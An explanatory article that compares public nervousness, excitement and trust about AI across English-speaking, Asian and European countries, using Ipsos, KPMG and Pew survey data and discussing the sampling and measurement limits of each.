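# How worry about AI differs between countries: the Ipsos AI Monitor and the KPMG trust studies

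## What are the Ipsos AI Monitor and the KPMG trust studies, and what do they ask?

People in English-speaking Western countries report more anxiety about AI than people in many Asian countries do. Much of the evidence for this comes from the AI Monitor, a yearly poll by the market research company Ipsos, and from a series of studies of trust in AI that researchers at two Australian universities have run with KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm.

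"English-speaking Western" here means Australia, Canada, Great Britain, Ireland, New Zealand and the United States, which Ipsos calls "the Anglosphere". The two programmes measure different things. In an Ipsos poll, people count as nervous if they agree with a statement about products and services that use AI. In a KPMG study, people count as worried if they pick the midpoint or higher on a five-point scale while thinking about one particular use of AI.

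### The Ipsos AI Monitor

Ipsos has run five waves of the survey.

| Published | Fieldwork | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19 November to 3 December 2021 | 28 |
| 2023 | May and June 2023 | 31 |
| 2024 | April and May 2024 | 32 |
| 2025 | March and April 2025 | 30 |
| 2026 | 20 March to 3 April 2026 | 32 |

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the first and second waves, so only the first wave predates it. That wave, reported in Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), had 19,504 respondents. (The press release, Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development*, has 19,504 near the top and 19,054 at the foot. The charts have 19,504 throughout, so 19,054 looks like a typo with two digits swapped.) The 2026 wave covered 23,532 adults under 75, about 1,000 in some countries and about 500 in the others.

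In the first wave respondents began with a short definition of AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". They then said how much they agreed or disagreed with a list of statements. Three statements from the series carry most of the international comparisons. All three are about "products and services using artificial intelligence", and respondents agree or disagree that these:

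- make them nervous
- make them excited
- have more benefits than drawbacks

Ipsos added the statement about excitement in 2023, so its data on excitement begin one wave later than its data on nervousness, which go back to 2022.

Nervousness and excitement are separate questions, and a person can agree with both. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that 52% of people were excited and 53% nervous, on average across 30 countries. These shares add up to 105%, so at least 5% of people agreed with both. Ipsos (2025) sees the overlap as a real tension in how people view technology. It points to its other polling, where a majority says technology is necessary for solving the world's problems, but most of those same people also agree that technical progress is "destroying our lives". Net excitement, the share excited minus the share nervous,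 combines the two answers. For the 2025 average it is minus 1 point.

The wording is narrower than the headlines drawn from it. "Products and services" suggests things a person might buy or use, and it is hard to know whether someone who fears for her job, or for humanity, would think of that fear when answering. The published figures also don't show how nervous people are. The 2022 report gives only the share of people in each country who agree with each statement, so someone who is slightly uneasy counts the same as someone who is terrified.

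Ipsos puts the precision of a national figure at plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for a sample of 1,000, and plus or minus 5 points for a sample of 500. It calls these ranges credibility intervals: the true figure lies inside them with 95% probability, provided the statistical model behind them is right. For comparison, the textbook margin for a purely random sample of *n* people, when opinion splits evenly, is

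1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

which comes to 3.1 points for 1,000 people and 4.4 points for 500. Ipsos therefore allows slightly more than the textbook does. A comparison between two countries needs more room again, because both figures carry error. With 1,000 people in each country the margin on the gap is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points; with 500 in each it is about 7. Two countries that sit next to each other in an Ipsos ranking are often indistinguishable.

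Ipsos calculates its "global country average" by adding up the national percentages and dividing by the number of countries, without adjusting for population. In the first wave, 78% of respondents in China and 38% in Belgium saw more benefits than drawbacks. The average for those two countries is 58%, although China has more than a hundred times as many people. Ipsos states that the figure is not an estimate of world opinion. The average can also change between waves because countries have joined or left the survey, even if nobody has changed their mind.

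### The KPMG trust studies

Two smaller studies, one of Australia in 2020 and one of five countries in 2021, came before the two large KPMG reports. The University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Writers often credit both reports to Melbourne, an understandable mistake because Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management, led both teams and the 2025 study still had its ethics approval from Queensland.

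Each national sample in the 2025 study has between 1,001 and 1,098 people. Respondents first answered questions about themselves and how well they understood AI. They then read a definition of AI adapted from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), along with everyday examples such as software that spots credit card fraud.

At that point the survey software split respondents at random into four equal groups. One group answered about generative AI, meaning tools that produce text, images or other content on request. Another answered about AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, and a third about AI that helps managers hire and promote. The fourth answered about AI systems in general. Everyone read a description of their assigned use, and the questions on trust, emotions, risks and regulation then referred to it.

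So a country's figure for worry in the KPMG study combines answers about four different uses of AI. Roughly 250 people per country had medical AI in mind, another 250 hiring software, and so on. The researchers used the same four-way split everywhere, so it doesn't favor one country over another. But across all countries, 52% of people were willing to trust AI in healthcare, against 42% to 45% for the other three uses, so a study that asked about a different set of uses would have produced a different overall number.

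The list of AI uses changed between the two reports. The 2023 study included AI for public safety and AI that recommends products to shoppers, and had no separate category for generative AI. When Gillespie and colleagues compare 2022 with 2024, they therefore use only the three categories common to both surveys (healthcare, human resources and AI in general) and the 17 countries that took part in both. On this matched comparison, willingness to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. Comparing the reports' headline figures instead would wrongly suggest that trust grew, since 61% of people were unwilling to trust AI or ambivalent about it in the 2023 report and 54% in the 2025 report.

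In the KPMG studies, Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. They ask seven questions about how willing people are to rely on a system's output and to share personal information with it, then combine the answers into one scale. The scale has seven points, from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", and anyone at "somewhat willing" or above counts as trusting. The 54% the report calls wary therefore include the 19% who chose the neutral midpoint.

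The researchers measure belief in AI's trustworthiness separately, with nine statements about whether systems are accurate, safe, ethical and so on. More people agree with those statements (58%) than are willing to trust AI systems (46%). This makes sense, because relying on a system exposes a person to its mistakes in a way that calling it accurate does not.

Respondents to the KPMG survey rate on a five-point scale how optimistic, excited or worried they feel when they think about the use of AI assigned to them. The report counts everyone who answers "moderately", "very" or "extremely" as worried. By this count, 62% of respondents in the 17 countries surveyed twice were worried in 2024, although the average answer was 3.0 out of 5, which corresponds to "moderately". Counting only "very" and "extremely" would give a much smaller share. The KPMG scale records degrees of worry, which the published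 Ipsos figures do not.

Professional translators put the questionnaire into each country's main language or languages, and separate translators put it back into English to catch shifts in meaning. The researchers dropped respondents who raced through or failed attention checks. They report a difference between countries only if it passes a strict test of statistical significance and accounts for at least about 3% of the variation in answers, because with 48,000 people almost any trivial difference would be statistically significant. However, they refined their new questions in two large pilot studies that covered only the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia before using them in the other countries.

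### Online panels and probability samples

Both programmes recruit through online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. The polling company draws a sample that matches official statistics on a few characteristics. The 2025 KPMG study used panels from Dynata, a commercial supplier, and the team matched the sample on age, gender and region. Ipsos uses its own platform, Global Advisor.

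For a probability sample, researchers choose at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as all postal addresses, so every person has a known probability of selection. That known probability justifies the usual margin of error. Researchers can't calculate this probability for an online panel, because people choose whether to join, and those without internet access have no chance of being selected.

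Gillespie and colleagues call their samples nationally representative, meaning that the mix of ages, genders and regions is about right, with some exceptions that they list. Generalising from these samples also assumes that panel members think about technology as their neighbours do. Both programmes acknowledge that some samples lean towards educated city dwellers, and the assumption is less secure for those samples. The Ipsos interval of 3.5 or 5 points rests on the same assumption, because it covers chance variation within the model but not error from who joins panels.

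### Who pays, and who controls the analysis

Ipsos is a listed company that sells research to more than 5,000 clients, according to the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022). It conducted the first wave of the Monitor for the Forum. The Monitor is now Ipsos's own product, and the company handles the questions, fieldwork and analysis. Part of its purpose is commercial. The 2025 edition looks at how companies' use of AI would affect public trust in them, which Ipsos's clients would like to know.

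An Australian government research grant and a university chair in organisational trust named after KPMG funded the 2023 KPMG report. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne paid for the 2025 report. University researchers led the design, analysis and writing of both reports, and the Melbourne team states that it worked independently. KPMG staff advised, and some of them helped produce the 2025 report.

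KPMG also advises companies on AI, so it has an interest in the finding that people would trust AI more if organisations adopted checks such as independent assurance. The funding should probably cause least concern in the comparison between countries, because it is harder to see what the firm would gain from Australians looking more worried than Indians.

### Which countries stand for "Asia"

The 2026 Ipsos wave covers eight Asian countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. The 2025 KPMG study covers five of these, leaving out Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. It also covers Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which it lists separately as Western Asia. Neither study covers Pakistan, Bangladesh, Vietnam or the Philippines, which together have several hundred million people.

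The surveys have covered more English-speaking countries over time. The first Ipsos wave and the 2023 KPMG report both included Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, but not Ireland or New Zealand. The 2025 KPMG study includes all six.

Gillespie and colleagues group most of their results another way, by whether the International Monetary Fund classifies a country's economy as advanced or emerging. They chose this division after seeing the pattern in their data, so the contrast is descriptive and does not test a prediction made beforehand. China and India count as emerging, China because its income per person is still well below that of rich countries, while Japan, South Korea, Singapore and all six English-speaking countries count as advanced. A KPMG figure for "emerging economies" therefore leaves out three of the study's five Asian countries and includes Brazil, Nigeria, Poland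 and a dozen others.

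## Are English-speaking publics more worried about AI than Asian publics?

English-speaking publics are more worried on average, but they differ from Asian publics much more in enthusiasm than in worry. In Ipsos's 2026 wave, about 65% of people in the six English-speaking Western countries agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous, compared with 49% in the eight Asian countries. About 35% in the English-speaking countries were excited, compared with 71% in the Asian countries.

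Nine continental European countries in the same wave averaged 47% nervous and 40% excited. Continental Europeans are about as calm as Asians and almost as unexcited as people in the English-speaking countries. The English-speaking countries differ from Asia mainly in excitement and from continental Europe mainly in nervousness. The claim that "the West is nervous about AI" therefore fits Canada well but Germany poorly.

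These averages, like Ipsos's own, ignore differences in population.

### Nervousness and excitement by country

The table shows the 2025 results from Ipsos, except for China and New Zealand, which did not take part that year. Their figures are from Ipsos (2024). The last column is the share who agree that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks.

| Country | Nervous (%) | Excited (%) | More benefits (%) |
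|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 67 | 40 | 47 |
| New Zealand (2024) | 66 | 43 | 48 |
| Canada | 64 | 31 | 40 |
| Ireland | 64 | 41 | 48 |
| United States | 64 | 38 | 42 |
| Great Britain | 61 | 37 | 43 |
| Average, English-speaking Western | 64 | 38 | 45 |
| India | 65 | 65 | 67 |
| Singapore | 58 | 67 | 73 |
| Thailand | 58 | 79 | 78 |
| Malaysia | 55 | 77 | 70 |
| Indonesia | 43 | 80 | 85 |
| South Korea | 40 | 69 | 67 |
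| China (2024) | 34 | 80 | 83 |
| Japan | 29 | 46 | 48 |
| Average, Asia | 48 | 70 | 71 |
| Hungary | 55 | 44 | 48 |
| Sweden | 55 | 34 | 43 |
| Netherlands | 52 | 39 | 43 |
| Spain | 51 | 45 | 53 |
| Belgium | 50 | 32 | 41 |
| France | 50 | 40 | 41 |
| Germany | 46 | 45 | 49 |
| Italy | 44 | 49 | 53 |
| Poland | 40 | 49 | 50 |
| Average, continental Europe | 49 | 42 | 47 |

The English-speaking countries are very similar. The shares of people nervous about AI are within 6 points of each other, which is about the margin of error for comparing two countries. Canada differs slightly on excitement, with 31% of people excited about AI, the lowest share in the 2025 survey.

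In the 2024 Ipsos survey, continental Europeans were among the least excited about AI, but they were not among the most nervous. An average of 47% were nervous across the ten continental European countries surveyed, compared with 50% across all 32 countries. Summaries of these surveys often group continental Europe with the English-speaking countries, as Ipsos did that year when it described both as the least likely to be excited and the most likely to be nervous. A year later, Ipsos described Europe separately, as less nervous than the English-speaking countries and with middling excitement.

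Excitement about AI is also high in some countries outside Asia. In 2025, 67% of people in Türkiye were excited, as were 66% in Peru, 65% in Mexico and 61% in South Africa. Ipsos plots every country on a chart of nervousness against excitement and labels the clusters. It labelled the enthusiastic cluster "Asia" in 2024 and "More Positive" in 2025.

### Differences within Asia

In 2026 the share of people nervous about AI was 63% in India, 61% in Thailand and 58% in Singapore, but 40% in China and 31% in Japan. The 32-point gap between India and Japan is twice the gap between the Asian and English-speaking averages. India and Thailand are about level with Britain, where Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts nervousness at 62%, while China and Japan are far below it.

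Nervousness was already high in India in the first wave, in late 2021, when Ipsos found more of it there (53%) than in any of the other 27 countries. The United States and South Africa were each one point behind.

A press release about the second wave, Ipsos' *AI is making the world and most Asian markets nervous* (2023), went further, claiming in its opening that Asians were the most nervous people in the 31 countries surveyed. The survey's results contradict this. The release gives India's 58% as the highest figure in Asia, but the six English-speaking countries ranged from 62% in Ireland to 69% in Australia.

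Many people in Asia who are nervous about AI must also be excited about it. In Thailand in 2025, 58% were nervous and 79% were excited, so at least 37% were both. The minimum is 32% in Malaysia and 30% in India, but only 7% in Australia. In Canada the two shares add up to less than 100%, so there may be no overlap. A nervous Thai seems quite likely to be excited about AI too, though some of the overlap could come from a habit of agreeing with survey statements.

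China, Indonesia and South Korea fit the common picture of Asian publics as keen on AI and untroubled by it. In India, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, excitement and nervousness are both high. Both are low in Japan, where 46% were excited and 29% nervous in 2025. About one in six people there took neither side on the question about nervousness.

### How nervousness has changed since 2021

Ipsos found that nervousness rose by an average of 12 points between its first wave, in late 2021, and its second, in mid-2023. It rose in every country that Ipsos surveyed both times, but the increases ranged from 24 points in Italy and 20 in France to 3 in Japan and 1 in South Africa.

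This jump widened the gap between English-speaking and Asian countries from about 12 points before ChatGPT to about 20 points in mid-2023. Four countries from each group took part in both waves. Average nervousness rose from about 51% to 65% in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, and from 38% to 45% in India, Japan, Malaysia and South Korea. Continental Europe started lower and rose almost as fast as the English-speaking countries, from 35% to 48% across the nine countries in the table above.

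Since then the overall average has hardly moved, at 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024, 53% in 2025 and 50% in 2026. In 2024 Ipsos asked whether worry about AI had peaked and would fall as people got used to the technology, or had reached a plateau and might rise again. Two waves later, worry still appears to be on a plateau.

(A reader may meet slightly different numbers for 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics about AI, reports a rise of 2 points to 52%, where Ipsos's own averages imply a rise of 3 points to 53%. The national figures average 50.4% in 2024 and 52.5% in 2025, so rounding explains the difference.)

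The flat average conceals movement in Asia. A dash in this table means that the country was not in that wave.

| Nervous (%) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 50 | 65 | 64 | 61 | 62 |
| India | 53 | 58 | 51 | 65 | 63 |
| Thailand | – | 57 | 52 | 58 | 61 |
| Singapore | – | 53 | 56 | 58 | 58 |
| China | 30 | – | 34 | – | 40 |
| Japan | 20 | 23 | 25 | 29 | 31 |

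Japan's figure has risen in every wave. No single increase exceeds the margin of error, but the total increase of 11 points does. China's 6-point rise between 2024 and 2026 is less certain, since it would exceed the margin of error with samples of 1,000 but not with samples of 500. China's 10-point rise since the first wave exceeds it with either sample size.

India's figures are harder to interpret. Nervousness there fell by 7 points in 2024 and rose by 14 in 2025, partly because 18% of Indian respondents took neither side in 2024, twice the average for all countries, and only about 10% did so a year later. Nervousness in India rose by 12 points from 2024 to 2026, but by only 5 points from 2023 to 2026.

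The 2024 and 2026 waves covered the same six English-speaking and eight Asian countries, so their averages are comparable. Nervousness stayed at about 65% in the English-speaking countries and rose from 44.5% to 49% in the Asian countries. Excitement fell from 38.5% to about 35% in the English-speaking countries and rose from 68% to 71% in the Asian countries. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed from 20 points to 16 on nervousness and widened from 30 points to 36 on excitement.

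Britain is a clear case of falling excitement. The share of British people excited about AI products fell from 42% in 2023 to 38% in 2024 and 37% in 2025, and Ipsos found 29% in 2026. Nervousness barely changed after 2023, so looking at that question alone would misleadingly suggest that British opinion had settled.

### Worry, optimism and perceived risks in the KPMG studies

The KPMG study asks people directly how worried they feel, and here the differences between countries are smaller. In the 2025 report, Gillespie and colleagues found these shares in the two groups of economies:

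| | Advanced (%) | Emerging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 64 | 56 |
| Optimistic | 61 | 82 |
| Concerned about specific risks | 79 | 78 |

The groups differ by 8 points on worry and 21 points on optimism. As in the Ipsos surveys, the gap in positive feeling is more than twice the gap in negative feeling. In both groups, most people are worried and most are optimistic.

Worry about specific risks differs little between English-speaking and Asian publics. Gillespie and colleagues asked about harms such as the loss of human contact, cybersecurity breaches, misinformation, deskilling and job loss, which they call areas of universal concern. Two in five people across the 47 countries had experienced or seen at least one such harm. Fewer people were concerned about biased treatment or environmental damage, though about a third reported seeing or experiencing these.

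The national results considerably weaken the claim that English-speaking publics are more worried about AI than Asian publics. Average scores on the five-point worry scale are much the same in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States as in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. People in China worry less. The table doesn't show this comparison because it groups Japan, South Korea and Singapore with the other advanced countries.

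This agrees with Ipsos on Singapore, where Ipsos also finds nervousness close to British levels, but not on South Korea or Japan. In 2025 Ipsos found that 40% were nervous in South Korea and 29% in Japan, compared with 64% in the United States.

In the KPMG study, Asian countries do stand out for trust, use and positive attitudes. Gillespie and colleagues name six emerging economies with consistently high scores, including India and China. They also name five advanced economies that score well for their group: Norway, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia. No English-speaking Western country is on either list.

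Australia's low trust in AI can easily be mistaken for unusual worry about it. HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use*, an article for human resources managers, reports that 36% of Australians are willing to trust AI and 78% are concerned about negative outcomes. The corresponding figures for emerging economies, which include Brazil, India and Nigeria, are 57% and 78%. So although Australians may be among the most nervous people in the Ipsos surveys, they are no more likely than people in emerging economies to be concerned about what AI could do.

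Worry has risen in the KPMG studies too. In the 17 countries that took part in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. Brazil had one of the steepest rises, from half of respondents to 75%. The 2025 report also gives average scores, but its 2022 average is 2.4 in the text and 2.6 in an appendix, so the percentages are the better guide.

The KPMG figures help to date the increase. Judging by Ipsos's first two waves alone, nervousness could already have risen during 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but the 13-point rise in the KPMG studies is measured from late 2022, just before the release. The two surveys use different questions, but together they suggest that much of the increase came between ChatGPT's release and the summer of 2023.

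### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

The KPMG and Ipsos surveys both found a 39-point gap between Australia and China in the share of people who see more good than bad in AI. In the KPMG study, 30% of Australians and 69% of Chinese respondents believed that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. In the 2024 Ipsos survey, 44% of Australians and 83% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks.

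The KPMG percentages are all lower, probably because respondents could also answer that benefits and risks are balanced. Across all 47 countries, 42% thought the benefits were greater, 32% thought the risks were greater, and 26% thought they were balanced. English-speaking countries rank low both on this question and on how many benefits people expect from AI.

The two survey programmes show different trends in how people weigh AI's benefits against its harms. Gillespie and colleagues report that fewer people now think the benefits outweigh the risks than in 2022, with the share in Brazil falling from 71% to 44%. In the Ipsos surveys, the share of Brazilians who saw more benefits than drawbacks barely changed, from 57% in late 2021 to 58% in 2025. Over the same period, the average share in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States rose from about 36% to 43%, while nervousness in those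 four countries rose from 51% to 64%.

The wording of the questions may explain some of this. A question about the "drawbacks" of products and services could bring to mind a chatbot that gives bad answers, and such products improved a lot between 2021 and 2025. "Risks" suggests something larger, like fraud or mass unemployment. An American could find AI products more useful every year and also grow more uneasy about where the technology is going.

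## How much of the difference comes from the way the surveys are done?

Differences in survey methods probably explain much of the gap in enthusiasm and less of the gap in worry. The best check is a third survey, which relied largely on random sampling instead of volunteers on online panels. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports its results for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation. Four English-speaking Western countries and four Asian ones were in both this survey and Ipsos's 2025 wave. People in the English-speaking countries were more worried than those in the Asian ones, by 20 points in the Ipsos results and 22 in Pew's. People in the Asian countries were more excited, by 28 points in the Ipsos results but only 6 in Pew's.

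### Who answers

Ipsos describes its samples in China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as more urban, more educated or more affluent than the general population. Japan and South Korea are the only Asian countries in its 2026 wave whose samples it does not describe this way.

The KPMG study has the same problem, which readers can measure because Gillespie and colleagues publish the education levels of each sample. The table compares their samples with official figures for adults aged 25 to 64. Most of the official figures are OECD data republished by the German research ministry (BMFTR) in *Population aged 25 to 64, by highest attained level of education*. The ministry's table has no figure for China, so the 19% comes from index.vn's *Canada leads global share of adults with college degrees or higher*, which also draws on OECD data.

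| Country | KPMG sample with a university degree (%) | Adults with a bachelor's degree or higher (%) | Adults with any tertiary qualification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 87 | 14 at most | 14 |
| China | 76 | – | 19 |
| South Korea | 73 | 41 | 56 |
| Japan | 57 | 35 | 56 |
| United States | 56 | 40 | 50 |
| Ireland | 53 | 56 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 45 | 54 |
| Canada | 47 | 39 | 65 |
| Australia | 44 | 42 | 53 |
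| New Zealand | 43 | 40 | 44 |

(The last column includes short vocational courses at college level, which some respondents may have reported as degrees and others as trade qualifications.)

The samples from the English-speaking countries are fairly close to their populations, with the American one furthest off. The Indian sample has about six times as many graduates as a representative sample would, and the Chinese sample about four times as many.

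The samples match the population even less well at the lower end of the education scale. About three quarters of Indian adults never finished upper secondary school, according to the BMFTR table, but only 1% of KPMG's Indian respondents, about ten people, had left school by the end of lower secondary. The figure for China's sample is also 1%, although the OECD's *To what level have adults studied?* lists China among the countries where adults' most common level of education is below upper secondary.

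This skew probably widens the measured gap between Asian and English-speaking countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that younger people, graduates and people with higher incomes trust AI more and use it more. In Pew's survey of 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues found that people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI in about half of the countries. A sample of Indian graduates is therefore likely to be more enthusiastic than Indians as a whole. The KPMG sample for China also has too few older people, who were more concerned than younger people in most of the countries Pew surveyed. Only 10% of the sample is over 65, while official statistics imply 17%.

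The KPMG team repeated its comparisons while controlling for age and education, using a statistical model to compare countries as if they all had the same mix of both. The differences between countries and between the two groups of economies remained. This is evidence against the simplest objection, that people surveyed in emerging economies seem keener on AI only because more of them are graduates.

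But a control can only adjust for differences among people who took the survey. The error in a panel's figure is

(share of adults the panel can't reach) × (average inside − average outside)

Suppose that 60% of a country's adults would never join an online panel, and that 50% of them are excited about AI, compared with 70% of everyone else. A survey of the panel would find 70% when the true figure is 58%, an error of 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. Controlling for education removes only the part of that 20-point difference that comes from schooling. A farmer with six years of school who answers online surveys for small rewards may see technology quite differently from a neighbour with the same schooling who is rarely online. The Indian sample also has about ten people with so little schooling, so any estimate of the effect of low education in India is a guess based largely on its effect elsewhere.

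### What Pew found with random samples

Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It interviewed people by phone in Canada, Britain, Japan and South Korea, and face to face in India and Indonesia. In the United States and Australia, it used panels whose members had been recruited by random sampling, so people could not sign up on their own.

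The table gives Pew's results for the eight countries and the net excitement calculated from each survey. For Pew, net excitement is the share of respondents who are mainly excited minus the share who are mainly concerned.

| Country | Mainly concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | Mainly excited (%) | Net, Pew | Net, Ipsos 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | −40 | −26 |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | −36 | −27 |
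| Canada | 45 | 45 | 9 | −36 | −33 |
| Great Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | −26 | −24 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | −18 | +37 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | −12 | +17 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | −3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | +6 | +29 |

Pew confirms the direction of the difference. Each of the four English-speaking countries has a larger share of people who are mainly concerned about AI, and lower net excitement, than any of the four Asian countries.

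The Asian enthusiasm in the Ipsos results mostly disappears in Pew's, however. Only South Korea has more people who are mainly excited than mainly concerned. The difference in average net excitement between the two groups is 28 points in Pew's survey, about two fifths smaller than the 48 points in the Ipsos survey.

Part of the difference must come from how the surveys ask the question. Someone who is both excited and nervous counts towards both feelings in an Ipsos poll, but falls into Pew's middle category. That can't be the whole explanation, because such a person adds nothing to net excitement in either survey. A popular middle option could also pull every country's net figure towards zero, but the average for English-speaking countries is further from zero in Pew (−35) than in Ipsos (−28), while the Asian average drops from +21 in Ipsos to −7 in Pew.

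Indonesia's results fit the idea that online panels miss less enthusiastic people. Its net figure is 55 points lower in Pew's survey, and 43% of Indonesians told Pew's interviewers that they had heard nothing about AI. Few of those people would probably be in an online sample where 80% are excited about AI products.

How representative the online samples are doesn't explain the results well in India, Japan or South Korea. India's online samples are among the least representative, yet its net figure barely changes between surveys. About a quarter of Indians gave Pew no answer to the question, so the survey may have missed opinions that would have changed the result. In Japan and South Korea, the figures fall by 29 and 23 points, although Ipsos doesn't flag those samples as unrepresentative. Differences in question wording, or between talking to an interviewer and filling in an online form,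 probably matter more there than who joined the panel.

Outside these eight countries, Pew's ranking differs more from Ipsos's. In Pew's survey, Italians tied with Americans as the most concerned, at 50%. Ipsos found only 44% of Italians nervous that year and 49% excited, which made Italy one of the more positive countries in Europe. Pew found 29% of Germans and 31% of Swedes mainly concerned, close to its figures for Japan and Indonesia. Pew did not survey China, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so its results can't confirm the very high excitement that Ipsos reports in three of them.

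### Could a habit of agreeing explain it?

Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Survey methodologists call this acquiescence, and they generally find more of it among people with less schooling and in cultures where open disagreement seems rude. Both of Ipsos's questions about feelings are statements to agree or disagree with. If acquiescence is stronger in Thailand than in Canada, Thais will look more excited than Canadians even if they feel the same.

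They will also look more nervous, so net excitement can serve as a check. In the 2026 Ipsos wave, it was positive in all eight Asian countries, from +3 in Singapore to +43 in China, and negative in all six English-speaking Western countries, from −20 in Ireland to −41 in Canada.

Call the true share of excited people *E* and the true share of nervous people *N*. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the people who don't share a feeling agree with the statement anyway. The survey then reports

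- excited: *E* + *a*(1 − *E*)
- nervous: *N* + *a*(1 − *N*)
- net excitement: (1 − *a*)(*E* − *N*)

Since *a* lies between 0 and 1, agreement bias of this kind shrinks net excitement but never changes its sign. If 60% are truly excited and 30% truly nervous, and *a* is 0.2, the survey reports 68% and 44%. Net excitement falls from 30 points to 24. So a habit of agreeing with everything can't turn a worried public into an enthusiastic one. (Singapore's +3 is too close to zero to say which side it is on.)

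The check assumes that people agree just as readily with both statements, but they may not. Someone who wants to seem modern, or polite about a product, might say they are excited when they aren't, and answer more honestly about being nervous. In China, this would have to be very common to erase the positive balance. Ipsos reports that 83% of people there are excited and 40% are nervous. If only 40% were really excited, about 72% of the rest would have to be claiming excitement. In Singapore or India, a small amount of this overstatement would be enough to erase the positive balance.

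Net excitement doesn't correct the figures for nervousness alone. If Indians often agree out of habit, 63% overstates how many are nervous, and the true difference in worry between India and Britain is larger than in Ipsos's figures.

The KPMG survey is a second check because people rated their feelings on a scale instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. Gillespie and colleagues still found less worry and more excitement in emerging economies than in advanced ones, with 74% excited compared with 51%. India and China were the two most optimistic of the 47 countries. Five of the six English-speaking countries were among the eight least optimistic, with Australia last. But Japan was also among those eight.

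### Why Japan looks calm in one survey and worried in another

In spring 2024, Ipsos found that 25% of people in Japan were nervous about AI products, one of the lowest shares in the survey. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% were worried. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months, and Ipsos's figure in spring 2025 was 29%.

The scoring explains some of this. A mildly uneasy person might not agree that AI makes her nervous, so Ipsos wouldn't count her, but she might choose "moderately" on the KPMG scale, which counts as worried. Researchers have often found that Japanese respondents favor the middle of a scale, which would lower Japan's Ipsos figure and raise its KPMG one.

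There are signs in the KPMG data that Japanese respondents are more likely to choose answers near the middle. Japan's average worry score is 3.1 out of 5, the same as Canada's and close to "moderately". Its average trust score is 3.5 out of 7, close to Australia's 3.6, yet 28% of Japanese respondents count as trusting AI, compared with 36% of Australians. We would expect this gap if more people in Japan chose middle answers, because the midpoint counts as not trusting.

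A preference for middle answers can't explain everything, though. The KPMG study scores excitement the same way as worry, so this preference should raise both figures, yet only 37% of Japanese respondents count as excited, 33 percentage points fewer than count as worried. Pew also found excitement less common than worry in Japan, by 12 points, but Ipsos found it more common in 2025, by 17 points. Changing the cut-off on one scale would not resolve this disagreement.

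Translation is one suspect. The two surveys use different English words, "nervous" and "worried", and each has to become a Japanese word with its own strength. A simple model of a survey answer shows why this matters:

answer = *t* + *k* × feeling + chance

Here *t* is how readily people in a country give a high answer regardless of what they feel, and *k* is how much their answers change with what they feel. Comparing two countries' averages is safe only if *t* and *k* are the same in both, which methodologists call measurement invariance. Back-translation, which the KPMG team used, is better at catching a word with the wrong meaning than one that is slightly too strong, since "anxious" and "uneasy" could both be translated back into English as "worried".

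When a survey measures one feeling with several questions, researchers can test for invariance by checking whether the answers are related in the same way in each country. Neither programme can do this for worry, because each measures it with a single question. The KPMG team reports that the items in its longer scales, such as trust, correlate well. This shows that the scales are consistent, but not that a 4 means the same in Tokyo as in Toronto. Another method is to describe an imaginary person's reaction to AI and ask respondents in each country how worried that person is. Differences between countries in these ratings then show how differently respondents use the scale.

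The kind of AI people have in mind may matter too. A quarter of the KPMG respondents were thinking of hiring software, and being judged by that is less pleasant than owning a better phone.

Pew's survey is perhaps the most informative for Japan, because people could say they were both excited and concerned about AI, and 55% of Japanese respondents did. The evidence doesn't show that the Japanese are relaxed about AI, though a reader of the Ipsos charts might conclude that they are.

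### Worry about products and worry about catastrophe

The questions in all three surveys are about products, particular uses and everyday harms. None is about catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of an advanced AI system or someone using one to cause mass deaths.

People's answers depend on what they are asked to picture. In 42 of the 47 countries in the KPMG study, people trusted AI most in healthcare. Someone might welcome a system that spots tumours and still think the race to build more powerful AI could end very badly, while someone who finds chatbots irritating might consider talk of catastrophe absurd. How countries rank on worry about AI products is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on worry about catastrophic risk, and an Ipsos chart doesn't show that Americans fear extinction more than Chinese people do.

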